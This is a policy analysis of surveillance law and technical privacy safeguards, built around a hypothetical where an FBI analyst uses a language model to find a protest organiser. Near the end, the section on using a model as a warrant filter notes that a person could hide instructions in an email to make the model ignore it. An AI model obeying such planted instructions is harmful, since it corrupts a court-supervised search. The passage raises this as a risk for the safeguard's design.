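Trying every rule on the same example also helps. Suppose Nadia, an American nurse, is organising a lawful march past a foreign consulate in Chicago, and an FBI analyst asks a language model who is organising it. The model can search three stores of data. One holds messages that agencies collected under Section 702, including some that Nadia sent to a cousin abroad who is a target. Another holds phone locations that the FBI bought from a broker, which show who has been meeting in a church hall. The third is the email account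 of Nadia's friend Sam, which the FBI obtained with a warrant in an unrelated fraud case. Nadia writes about Saturday, banners and a megaphone but never uses the word "protest", and the analyst does not know her name, but a model can still find her, as Just Security points out.

### One warrant rule for both kinds of data

California nearly abolished the line in 2015, when it passed its Electronic Communications Privacy Act (CalECPA). The law professor Susan Freiwald explained in *Celebrating CalECPA* that state and local agencies need a probable-cause warrant for emails and texts, and also for metadata such as locations and calling patterns. The same rule applies whether they get the data from a company or search a phone directly. The National Law Review's *California Requires Warrant to Search Electronic Communications* lists dates and IP addresses among the protected information. California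 judges therefore rarely need to decide whether a web address or a subject line is content.

The rule has exceptions for consent and for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A California State Assembly summary also lists subpoenas and pen register orders as alternatives to a warrant, though police cannot use subpoenas this way to investigate crimes. The California Law Revision Commission (2025) has recommended a rule on notifying customers of such subpoenas. One objection to the draft was that it would hinder civil and regulatory investigations.

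California's warrant requirement did not stop police from making bulk requests. The ACLU of Northern California (2023) found that California police sent Google more than 1,900 geofence warrants in 2020, more than any other state's police or the federal government. That was about 48 warrants per million residents, compared with about 28 in Texas. This is good evidence that investigators can work under the rule. It is also evidence that a warrant requirement does little to protect bystanders when judges will approve a warrant covering everyone in an area.

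CalECPA also requires agencies to report warrants that have no known target, and the state must publish these reports. The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021) compared the state's database with Google's count. Google had received 3,655 geofence requests from California between 2018 and 2020, but the journalists could find only 41 in the database. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Google's count included revised requests and some from agencies outside the state, and some police entries were too vague to classify. Even so, the database held only 186 warrants for 2020 that mentioned Google at all, while Google counted 1,909 geofence requests that year. The Act sets no specific penalty for failing to report. According to EFF, the warrant data was missing from the state's website from summer 2022 until February 2023. When the data was available,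 EFF used it to find a warrant that the police at the University of California, Berkeley, had filed for the phone records of people who attended a protest.

CalECPA's remedy is weaker than the one first proposed. The original bill would have barred all evidence that police obtained in breach of the Act. After the state's sheriffs objected that they should not lose evidence over "technical violations", legislators changed the text to let defendants ask a judge to exclude it. In *Price v. Superior Court* (2023), a murder case, the California Court of Appeal let prosecutors keep geofence evidence although police had broken the Act's rules on notifying people. The court repeated in *People v. Clymer* (2024) that the Act allows exclusion without requiring it. In *People v. Meza*, it found that a geofence warrant satisfied CalECPA but was too broad for the Fourth Amendment. EFF objected that the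 Act was meant to protect people more than the Constitution does. Accurso's *California Court Rejects Geofence Warrant* reports that a trial judge had earlier found that a San Francisco geofence warrant violated both CalECPA and the Fourth Amendment.

Mintz's *California May Limit Law Enforcement's Warrantless Data Collection* (2015), written while CalECPA was still a bill, counted five other states that had recently passed similar laws. But state laws don't bind federal agencies, and CalECPA mostly regulates how police get data, not what software does with it afterwards.

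### Protection by category

*Chatrie* protects records of a phone's movements whether or not they count as content. Congress could extend that approach by listing other kinds of record to protect. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (S. 4082), a U.S. Senate bill, would do this in its sixth part. Democrats Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren and Republicans Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis introduced it on 12 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee.

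Under the bill, federal agencies would need a warrant to make a company hand over location information, web browsing records or search queries. The bill counts instructions to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies as search queries, which would settle a question that courts have barely begun to consider. It also lets one record belong to several categories and be content as well. No one would have to decide whether a URL is an address or a message, because agencies would need a warrant either way.

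Other metadata would get smaller increases in protection. Agents would need a court order based on specific facts to get call records, instead of a subpoena. The standard for a pen register would rise to the same level, and the law would say that a judge "may" approve one, instead of "shall" as it does today. Agents could still subpoena a customer's name, but only if they already had an identifier such as a username or network address. They could not subpoena a company to identify everyone who had done a particular thing. The rule letting officials read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant would disappear.

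Courts can apply categories easily until new technology produces information that doesn't fit them. The bill defines location information as information from a radio signal, so it excludes a photograph of a number plate and a model's guess at where somebody lives based on what she writes. The changes bind only federal agencies, so they would not affect a county deputy searching a plate database.

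### Grading by sensitivity, quantity or crime

A law could require a stronger justification for more revealing data, as the EU's court does, instead of listing categories. This rule would cover both metadata and machine-made labels. But a judge would have to estimate what a request might reveal, which would depend on the software used to analyze the data. Location records, for instance, became more sensitive when AI agents became able to put names to them with little effort. A police officer could not tell from the statute whether a particular request needed a warrant, and the answer might change the following year.

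The quantity of records is easier to measure, so a rule could depend on that. Congress could let police see a week of call records on a court order and require a warrant for anything longer. The Supreme Court has declined to draw such a line for phone locations, but a legislature could still draw one for other records. Police could avoid the limit by splitting their requests, unless the law added them together, including those from other agencies. A limit on days per person also would not restrict requests for a few minutes of data from thousands of people.

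The simplest approach is to vary the rules by the crime under investigation, because the police must name it anyway. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* recommends model legislation that allows searches for unknown people only in serious felony cases. A judge would have to approve each stage, and police would have to delete anything they collected unlawfully. These rules would fix much of what Justice Jackson criticised in the *Chatrie* warrant, where officers chose for themselves whose data to request next.

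### Limits on use

All these rules apply mainly when the government collects data. Orin Kerr argued in 2015 that for digital searches the law should also restrict how the data is used later. Police who search a computer usually copy the whole drive, because evidence can be anywhere on it. Kerr would let them look through everything but use only what the warrant describes. In a Connecticut case, for example, army investigators copied an accountant's files in 2003 to look for evidence about two of his clients, and tax agents searched the same copies in 2006 for evidence against the accountant himself.

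Under CalECPA, a warrant must order police to seal any information unrelated to its purpose, and police need a further court order to use that information. The government already faces restrictions on using Americans' information collected under Section 702 in criminal trials. A bill, S. 4082, would extend those restrictions to civil and administrative cases, such as a dispute over a visa or a licence.

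The bill also covers leads from surveillance. Where the law requires the government to notify people that its evidence derives from surveillance, evidence would count as derived if agents would not originally have had it without the surveillance, even if they later obtained it another way. If a model flagged Nadia and agents then found the same facts on her public social media page, they could not use the page to avoid notifying her.

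Use limits cover machine reading well because they do not depend on the kind of data or who reads it, but they are much harder to enforce outside a courtroom. If a model's answer only leads an officer to watch somebody's house, nobody may ever learn where the idea came from. Use limits would also stop investigators from using some chance discoveries, though a judge could allow the evidence in serious cases.

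### A warrant for queries about Americans

S. 4082's best-known provision would limit access to data that agencies already hold under Section 702. Analysts can now search that data for Americans without a warrant. The bill would bar officials from reading the results of a query about an American or anyone in the United States unless a court had already authorised surveillance or a search of that person. Exceptions cover consent, certain cybersecurity work, and emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. A separate section would apply the same rule to foreign intelligence collected outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, including under Executive Order 12333.

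The drafters evidently considered software, because a query would include retrieval by "manual or automated means", even from a smaller set of data produced by an earlier query. This seems to cover the filtering tools that the surveillance court reportedly barred in March. The rule would apply if the analyst used a term associated with an American, or if finding information about Americans was a significant purpose of the query. Agencies would also have to attribute every automated query to the employee who caused it, so the log would name a responsible person even if an agent invented its own search terms.

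A model could still label every message in advance, since the restriction applies only when somebody retrieves results. An analyst with a truly foreign question could also read an American's message if it turned up in the answer. Just Security's article supports the bill but recommends that Congress also require agencies to show that their rules on queries, masked names and deletion still work when they use language models.

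The bill would renew Section 702 until April 2030, but Congress let the law lapse without passing it. Senator Mike Lee's office mentions two other reform bills, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty Act, in *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*. Wyden told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real reform, and he opposes renewing the programme before the new Congress without major changes. All three bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

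### Counting each reading by a model

Restore the Fourth thinks a rule about queries doesn't address the problem if a model can read the whole database. It wants the law to count a query, for both reporting and warrants, each time a government-contracted language model ingests an American's communications. One prompt run over a million Americans' messages would count as a million queries, whereas the FBI reported only a few thousand searches about Americans in 2025.

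This is the only proposal that directly regulates machine reading, but it has practical problems. To count Americans' messages, an agency must know which ones they are, and analysts currently presume that a person of unknown nationality is foreign. Translation and indexing would make up most of the totals and hide the few questions that ought to worry an auditor. Requiring a warrant for each ingestion would also stop a model from finding Americans' messages so that they could be deleted. The wording would not cover simpler software, and it might not cover a free model that an agency ran on its own computers without a contract.

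A narrower rule would be easier to defend. It could require agencies to report publicly how many messages their models read and for what purpose, and to get a warrant only to see results about an American. Under this rule, agencies could still use models to translate messages.

### A ban on buying data

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate did not pass it. Its principle is that agencies should not be able to buy what they would otherwise need a court's permission to get. Montana adopted a state version in 2025. S. 4082 includes a broader ban under the same name that would stop federal law enforcement agencies from buying almost any personal data about Americans, whether or not they would need a warrant for it. Under that ban, courts would not have to decide whether *Chatrie* applies to willing sellers.

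The ban expressly covers derived data, so a broker could not sell the FBI a score for how likely someone is to join protests. Agencies also could not get the data from another agency that had bought it. There are exceptions for background checks with consent and for information that people published themselves, but the exception for public information does not apply to location or biometric data. State and local police could keep buying data and would only have to report each year what they bought and how much they spent.

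Intelligence agencies would face a separate ban with a broader exception. They could acquire a dataset if they could not reasonably separate out Americans' data beforehand, but they would have to remove what they could before using it. Location data often comes with a device number but no nationality, so this exception could apply to many purchases. Auditors could easily check contracts and invoices, but they would have more difficulty checking whether an agency had removed enough data.

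### Duties to delete

Under S. 4082, agencies would have to destroy Section 702 information about people in the United States or Americans abroad within five years, unless litigation or an authorised proceeding required them to keep it. This would apply to messages that nobody has evaluated and to evaluated messages "not specifically known to contain foreign intelligence". The bill does not specify whether a model's judgement is enough to make something "known".

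It also does not mention derived data here, although it does in the sections on buying. A court might conclude that agencies could keep summaries and embeddings after deleting the messages. If an agency had trained a model on the messages, as Israel's Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do with its intercepts, deleting them would not remove what the model had learned. A five-year limit also does little about software that can read a message within seconds of its arrival. It mainly prevents an agency from applying newer models to conversations more than five years old.

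### Which cases would investigators lose?

The California District Attorneys Association warned in 2023 that a bill against geofence and keyword warrants would deprive police of information they use to solve shootings, bombings and rapes. LAist's *California's Digital Privacy Battle* describes one such case. Adbadalla Thabet was shot dead in 2019 while taking cash from his family's petrol stations to a bank in Los Angeles County. Police thought the killers had followed him all morning, so they asked Google which devices had been at six places he visited within five hours. The results led police to Daniel Meza and Walter Meneses, neither of whom contested the murder charges.

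The bill's sponsor agreed to narrow it to protecting abortion clinics and gender-affirming care. Unless the police had found another lead, an outright ban might well have left the killers in *Meza* free. The case is a much weaker argument against requiring warrants, because the police had one. The appeal court found that warrant too broad but upheld the convictions because the officers had relied on it in good faith. Under a stricter rule, officers could have asked only for devices that appeared at several of the six places.

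A less obvious drawback of a warrant rule for metadata is that police often use call records to build the probable cause a warrant requires. They did so in *Smith v. Maryland*, where they also had other evidence against Smith, but some investigations start with much less.

Intelligence officials make a similar argument about queries. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said in 2024 that searching Section 702 data for an American had helped agents stop a planned attack on critical infrastructure. If agents already had good evidence that the person was working with terrorists, a court might have approved the search under S. 4082. But contact with a foreign suspect is often not enough for probable cause, and agents cannot use the emergency exception until they know there is an emergency. The bill therefore seems likely to prevent some useful searches, although its exceptions would allow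 many of those the FBI runs to warn Americans about hackers.

Buying data has given officials at least one striking success. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that bought location data had shown phones crossing the Mexican border through what turned out to be a smugglers' tunnel ending at a closed KFC restaurant in Arizona. Officials could not have asked for a warrant for the restaurant before they had a reason to suspect it, so a ban on buying data would have denied them this lead. Bought data is valuable to officials because they can use it without first suspecting anybody.

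| Rule | Covers metadata? | Covers machine reading of data already held? | Can a court or auditor apply it? | Cost to investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One warrant rule | Yes | Only by sealing unrelated material | Yes | Moderate: fewer early leads |
| Listed categories | If listed | No | Yes, until the list goes out of date | Moderate |
| Grading | Yes | Not if it governs only collection | Easily by crime, poorly by sensitivity | Depends on the thresholds |
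| Limits on use | Yes | Yes | In court, but rarely outside it | Fewer chance discoveries |
| Warrant for queries about Americans | Only metadata that would need a warrant | When somebody retrieves results | Mostly, from logs | High for first checks on a suspect |
| Counting each reading | Probably not | Yes | Only if agencies know who is American | High with warrants, low with reporting alone |
| Ban on buying | Yes | Mostly by keeping data out | Yes, from purchase records | Loss of leads without a suspect |
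| Duty to delete | Yes | Only by limiting its duration | Yes for messages, less so for summaries | Low, except in old cases |

### Who is organising the protest?

The next table applies each rule, on its own, to the FBI analyst's question. "Yes" means the rule would stop the model's answer from reaching the analyst.

| Rule | Section 702 messages | Bought locations | Sam's emails |
|---|---|---|---|
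| One warrant rule | No | No | Yes, through the sealing rule |
| Listed categories | No | Only if courts treat buying as a search | No |
| Grading at collection | No | No | No |
| Limits on use | No, but they restrict its use against Nadia | No | Yes |
| Warrant for queries about Americans | Probably | No | No |
| Counting each reading, with warrants | Yes | No | Probably |
| Ban on buying | No | Yes | No |
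| Duty to delete | Only after five years | No | No |

Nobody typed Nadia's name, so the query rule would apply only if finding Americans was a significant purpose of the question. It almost certainly was, because the question was about a march in Chicago. The analyst could not get a warrant, because a lawful march provides no probable cause and the analyst doesn't know whom to name. The existing requirement of a foreign-intelligence purpose should also forbid the question, but the FBI has often violated that requirement.

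Blocking all three routes would require combining the query warrant, the ban on buying, and a sealing rule like California's. Investigators could still read Sam's emails for evidence of fraud and read the cousin's foreign correspondence. The combined rules would not bind the Chicago police, who could buy the same location data and ask the same question.

The analyst could also ask whether a foreign government is behind the march, which is a legitimate intelligence question. Nadia's messages to her cousin might well appear in the answer. The analyst's right to read them would then depend on whether finding American organisers was also a significant purpose. An auditor would have the prompt and a written justification, which the model might have drafted. It would help if the auditor could rerun the question and count how many of the people named in the answer were Americans with no link to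 any foreign government.

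## Which technical safeguards could do the line's work?

The legal rules that would keep Nadia's name from the analyst work only if the FBI obeys them or an auditor notices when it does not. Engineers can also build systems in which an agency, or the company holding the data, never gets the messages in readable form or gets only part of them.

### Encryption

With end-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys that unlock a message. The company carrying the message cannot read it, so nobody can run a language model over the company's copy. But the company has to deliver the message, so it usually sees who wrote to whom, when and from which network address.

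End-to-end encryption builds the old legal line between metadata and content into software. It fits the best justification for that line, which is that a carrier needs the address but not the letter. But a judge cannot lift encryption the way a judge can lift legal protection. With a warrant, police can make an email provider hand over a suspect's messages, but a company without the keys has no readable messages to give. The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, whose members include Europol, points out that encryption can stop police from reaching evidence even when they act within their powers. They then have to get hold of the sender's or recipient's device.

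Messages also remain readable at both ends. If Nadia's cousin pastes their chat into a chatbot, the chatbot company can read it. Packet sizes and timing can also reveal information, as the experiments on chatbot traffic showed.

How much metadata the company keeps depends on design and law. When a grand jury subpoenaed Signal in 2016, the service could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. In India, by contrast, large messaging services must be able to identify the first sender of a message if a court or designated authority orders it, without disclosing what the message said, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. A service cannot know in advance which message it will be asked about, so it would probably have to keep some trace of every one.

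### Keeping data on the phone

In July 2025 Google moved Location History from its own servers to users' devices. It told the Supreme Court in *Chatrie* that it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Users can still keep an end-to-end encrypted backup on Google's servers, as 9to5Google's *Google will store Location History, Maps Timeline on your device for privacy* reported when Google announced the change in 2023.

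The change stops police from asking Google who was near a given place, such as the credit union. They can still get a warrant for a suspect's phone and look at where it has been, but they have to identify the suspect first. The change doesn't affect cell tower records, or other apps that send locations to their makers and, through them, to brokers.

EPIC, an American privacy group, was sceptical of the announcement because it believed Google had broken its 2022 promises about location data. Google has now made the move, but no law required it, and a later update could reverse it. Google also said it would cut the default retention period for the records from 18 months to three, which limits what police can find on a phone they seize.

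A language model small enough to run on a phone could similarly summarise its owner's messages without giving the provider a copy.

### Scanning messages on the device

In client-side scanning, software on the phone checks a message before encrypting it or after decrypting it, and reports what it finds to someone else. The message still travels encrypted, but the sender can no longer count on only the recipient learning its contents.

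Apple designed a system in 2021 to find known images of child sexual abuse in photos users uploaded to its cloud service. *The Apple PSI System* describes the cryptography, a form of private set intersection, which lets two parties find the items their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until the number of matching photos passed a threshold. Security researchers objected that a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, and Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

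The European Union has argued over scanning since 2022. A temporary exemption from its privacy rules let companies voluntarily scan messages for child abuse material. In March 2026 the Parliament voted 311 to 228 against prolonging the exemption (European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026)), and it lapsed on 3 April. On 23 July the member states approved a new version that runs until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. France voted for it but complained that the exclusion was too broad, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026).

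Negotiators are trying to agree on permanent rules. The member states and the Commission want to make voluntary scanning permanent, and at least nine countries want it to cover new images and grooming as well as known images. The Parliament wants to allow scanning only of particular suspects, with a judge's approval. By June the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that a proposal from Ireland, which chairs the member states' meetings, would remove the explicit protection for encryption. The proposal leaked on 1 December. The German Bar Association warns that without the protection, companies could scan messages on users' devices. The talks are due to end on 8 December, though agreement looked uncertain when Reuter wrote.

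By 1 December, 594 scientists and researchers had signed a letter against the proposal, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They compare client-side scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes. They also dispute the accuracy of perceptual hashes, the usual method of matching known images, which are meant to work even after an image has been resized or slightly altered. They say recent research shows that these hashes are much less precise than their makers claimed, and that an attacker could produce false matches against hundreds of thousands of people. If that is right, the Fifth and Sixth Circuits were too confident when they let officers open matching files without a warrant.

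The case for scanning is also serious. The Commission says reports of newly created abuse material have grown more than 200-fold in three years, and reports of grooming twelvefold (CADE Project's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*). Those figures partly reflect how hard companies look, but each report may concern a real child. Software that matches known images looks only for files on a fixed list. Grooming has no fixed wording, so detecting it requires a model to interpret everyone's conversations. The signatories know of no system for this with an error rate below a few per cent, and errors at that rate would expose a great many innocent conversations to reviewers.

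### Decrypting only the overlap

Police often want one fact from a large set of records. After three bank robberies, the FBI collected the records of about 150,000 phones that had been near the banks and found that only one had been near all three at the right times. Its owner was one of the robbers, but the FBI had also obtained the numbers of nearly 150,000 other people.

*Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum, 2014) describes a way to find the phone investigators are looking for without identifying the others. Several agencies each hold a secret key, and nobody can read a record unless all of them cooperate. The main step uses commutative encryption, which gives the same result whatever order the agencies apply their keys in.

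Suppose three agencies hold the keys 3, 5 and 7, and phones have numbers between 2 and 11. To lock a number, an agency raises it to the power of its key, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. For phone 7, the first agency computes 7³ = 343, which leaves 21. The second computes 21⁵, which leaves 14, and the third computes 14⁷, which leaves 19. Any other order also gives 19, because the result is always the remainder of 7 to the power 3 × 5 × 7.

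| Cell tower near | Phones connected | What the agencies see, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| First bank | 2, 5, 7, 11 | 14, 15, 18, 19 |
| Second bank | 3, 7, 10 | 16, 17, 19 |
| Third bank | 2, 6, 7 | 12, 18, 19 |

Only 19 is on all three lists. Each agency removes its own lock from it, and the result is phone 7. They leave the other numbers locked, but they learn that some phone, shown as 18, was near both the first and third banks.

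In practice the keys would be hundreds of digits long. The records would also first be encrypted with a different method that gives the same phone a new code every time, so nobody could compare the lists before the agencies began. The keys must be divided among the agencies, because an agency that held all of them could encrypt every possible phone number and look up the results. Dividing them also gives each agency a veto, since any one of them can delete its key if the overlap is larger than expected, and then nobody learns any names.

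The first version took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, cut that to 10.5 minutes. They also built a method for tracing a suspect's contacts through several phone companies. If everyone calls 30 people, a three-step search reaches 30³ = 27,000 people, nearly all of them irrelevant. Their system collected 27,000 encrypted records in under two minutes, and the agencies could then decrypt only those that also appeared on another list, such as one from a cell tower.

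The method suits crimes with several locations, such as the *Meza* murder, where it would probably have revealed only the killers' phones and the victim's own. It would not have helped in *Chatrie*, where there was only one crime scene and so no second list to compare. It would not satisfy Judge Reeves either, because the companies would still have to search everybody's records. It fits better with Orin Kerr's view that the size of a search depends on what the filter exposes.

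For a single location, a judge could at least limit the number of people a geofence covers. *The Problem of Dynamic Spatial Sampling and Geofence Surveillance* (2026) proposes setting the geofence's radius from maps of population density. In the simplest case, the expected number of people is the density times the area. In a neighbourhood with 2,000 people per square kilometre, a circle with a radius of 150 metres contains about 141 people. If the judge allows 50, the radius must shrink to about 89 metres.

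No police force appears to have used the intersection method for a warrant. Related cryptography has come closer to being used elsewhere in government. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) describes a version built to the requirements of a government organisation that links records from several sources. Treiber, Müllmann and colleagues (2022) proposed a way for police forces to exchange data without a central database.

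In *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, Feigenbaum and Ford respond to critics who told them that agencies would never adopt such a system, or that a compliant court would set the limits so high that they meant nothing. They accept that this describes how surveillance works now, but think that public pressure and rulings excluding evidence could change it. Another objection is that if police had a privacy-preserving way to use metadata, governments would find it easier to resist networks that create less of it. Google's change to Location History strengthens this objection. If police had been using such a protocol on those records, they would have had a good argument for keeping them on Google's servers.

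### Releasing only totals

A model can also read every message and report only on groups of conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described such a system, Clio, which it uses to study how people use its Claude models. Claude first writes a short description of each conversation, under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones together, and Claude writes a title and summary for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and Claude then checks the remaining summaries for private information. Analysts see only the groups that pass. In a test on invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94 per cent accuracy.

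Most of these tests depend on a model's judgement about what identifies a person. A summary can also cover a group large enough to pass and still be revealing, for example a summary about nurses at one hospital who plan to strike.

Researchers at Google published a stricter design, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the result. If *M* is the system and *S* is any set of possible results, then

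Pr[*M*(data with Nadia) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(data without Nadia) ∈ *S*] + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. The number δ is tiny, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. At ε = 1, including Nadia's messages can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from δ. The system achieves this by adding random noise. If 1,204 people wrote about the march, it might report 1,201, and nobody could tell from that number whether Nadia was one of them.

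The noise added by differential privacy hides small groups as well as individuals, so the results are less detailed than Clio's. Even perfect differential privacy would protect Nadia but not the march, because officials could still learn how many people planned to go and which districts they lived in.

A system that reports on groups may also let its operator identify the people in them. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts generating spam for search engines, and then banned them. That is a sensible use for a company policing its own service, but an intelligence agency could use the same method to identify protesters from a summary about a protest.

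### A model as a filter

Suppose a judge lets investigators search Sam's account for evidence of fraud. Normally they would look through all 27,000 emails. Instead, a model could read the emails, give investigators those the warrant covers and seal the rest, including Nadia's messages about banners and a megaphone.

When agents seize a lawyer's files, the Justice Department already uses a separate "filter team" to remove confidential messages before the investigators see them. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit rejected this arrangement for files seized from a Baltimore law firm, partly because it let the government's own staff make decisions that belong to a judge. A model that the investigators set up and instructed themselves would have the same defect. A judge would need to approve the model's instructions, which in effect define the search, and someone outside the investigation should run the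 model.

The model will make two kinds of error. It may release private emails that have nothing to do with fraud, which a reviewer can count by reading what it released. It may also seal relevant emails, which are harder to find. To estimate how many, a reviewer could read a random sample of the sealed emails. If none of the *n* emails in the sample is relevant, then with 95 per cent confidence the share of relevant emails in the sealed pile is below roughly 3/*n*. Suppose the model released 900 emails and sealed 26,100. If a sample of 300 contained nothing relevant, there could still be up to about 260 relevant emails in the sealed pile. A sample of 3,000 with nothing relevant would lower that limit to about 26, but it would take a full working week to read and would expose much more of Sam's private life to the reviewer.

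Some of the missed emails might help Sam, so defence lawyers would need to search the sealed pile too. Someone who expects a search could also hide instructions in an email to make the model ignore it.

Checking any of this requires a log that records the model version, the exact instruction, the decision on each email and the name of anyone who opened one. If each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, and an outsider holds a copy of the latest hash, nobody can change or delete an entry without detection. An auditor could run the same model with the same instruction and compare the results, as long as the agency had kept that version and its settings. EU rules on automated police data exchange already require a recorded justification for each query, and the agency that runs the exchange's router must log all processing (EUR-Lex).

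A log covers only what happens inside the system, so it will not show that an analyst copied the emails and ran another model on them elsewhere. The FBI has already used a filtering tool that nobody audited.

### Who can switch them off?

| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it | Could an agency switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | The messaging company | Not alone, though it can break into a device, or a legislature can require scanning |
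| Storage on the device | The company that makes the app | No, but the company can |
| Decrypting only the overlap | Phone companies and several agencies | Only if all the key holders agree, or if it can still demand the raw records |
| Releasing only totals | Whoever holds the messages | Yes, if it runs the system |
| Model as a filter | The agency, or a judge who makes it a condition of the warrant | Yes, if it also holds the unfiltered messages |

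The first two safeguards are hardest for an agency to remove because the agency never receives the data. But they don't protect messages and locations already in its databases, and they depend on companies whose interests may change.

For data the agency holds, the best available protection is to divide control. The agency could, for example, encrypt the Section 702 messages it stores and let a court hold one of the keys. The analyst who asked about the march could not get an answer without the court's help. But no model could translate or label the messages in advance, and intelligence officials would object that they could not find a threat they did not already suspect. A compromise would be to let a model process the messages on machines the court controls, and to release a result only when the analyst's question met the legal test. Somebody independent would have to inspect those machines,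 which could be difficult on a classified network.
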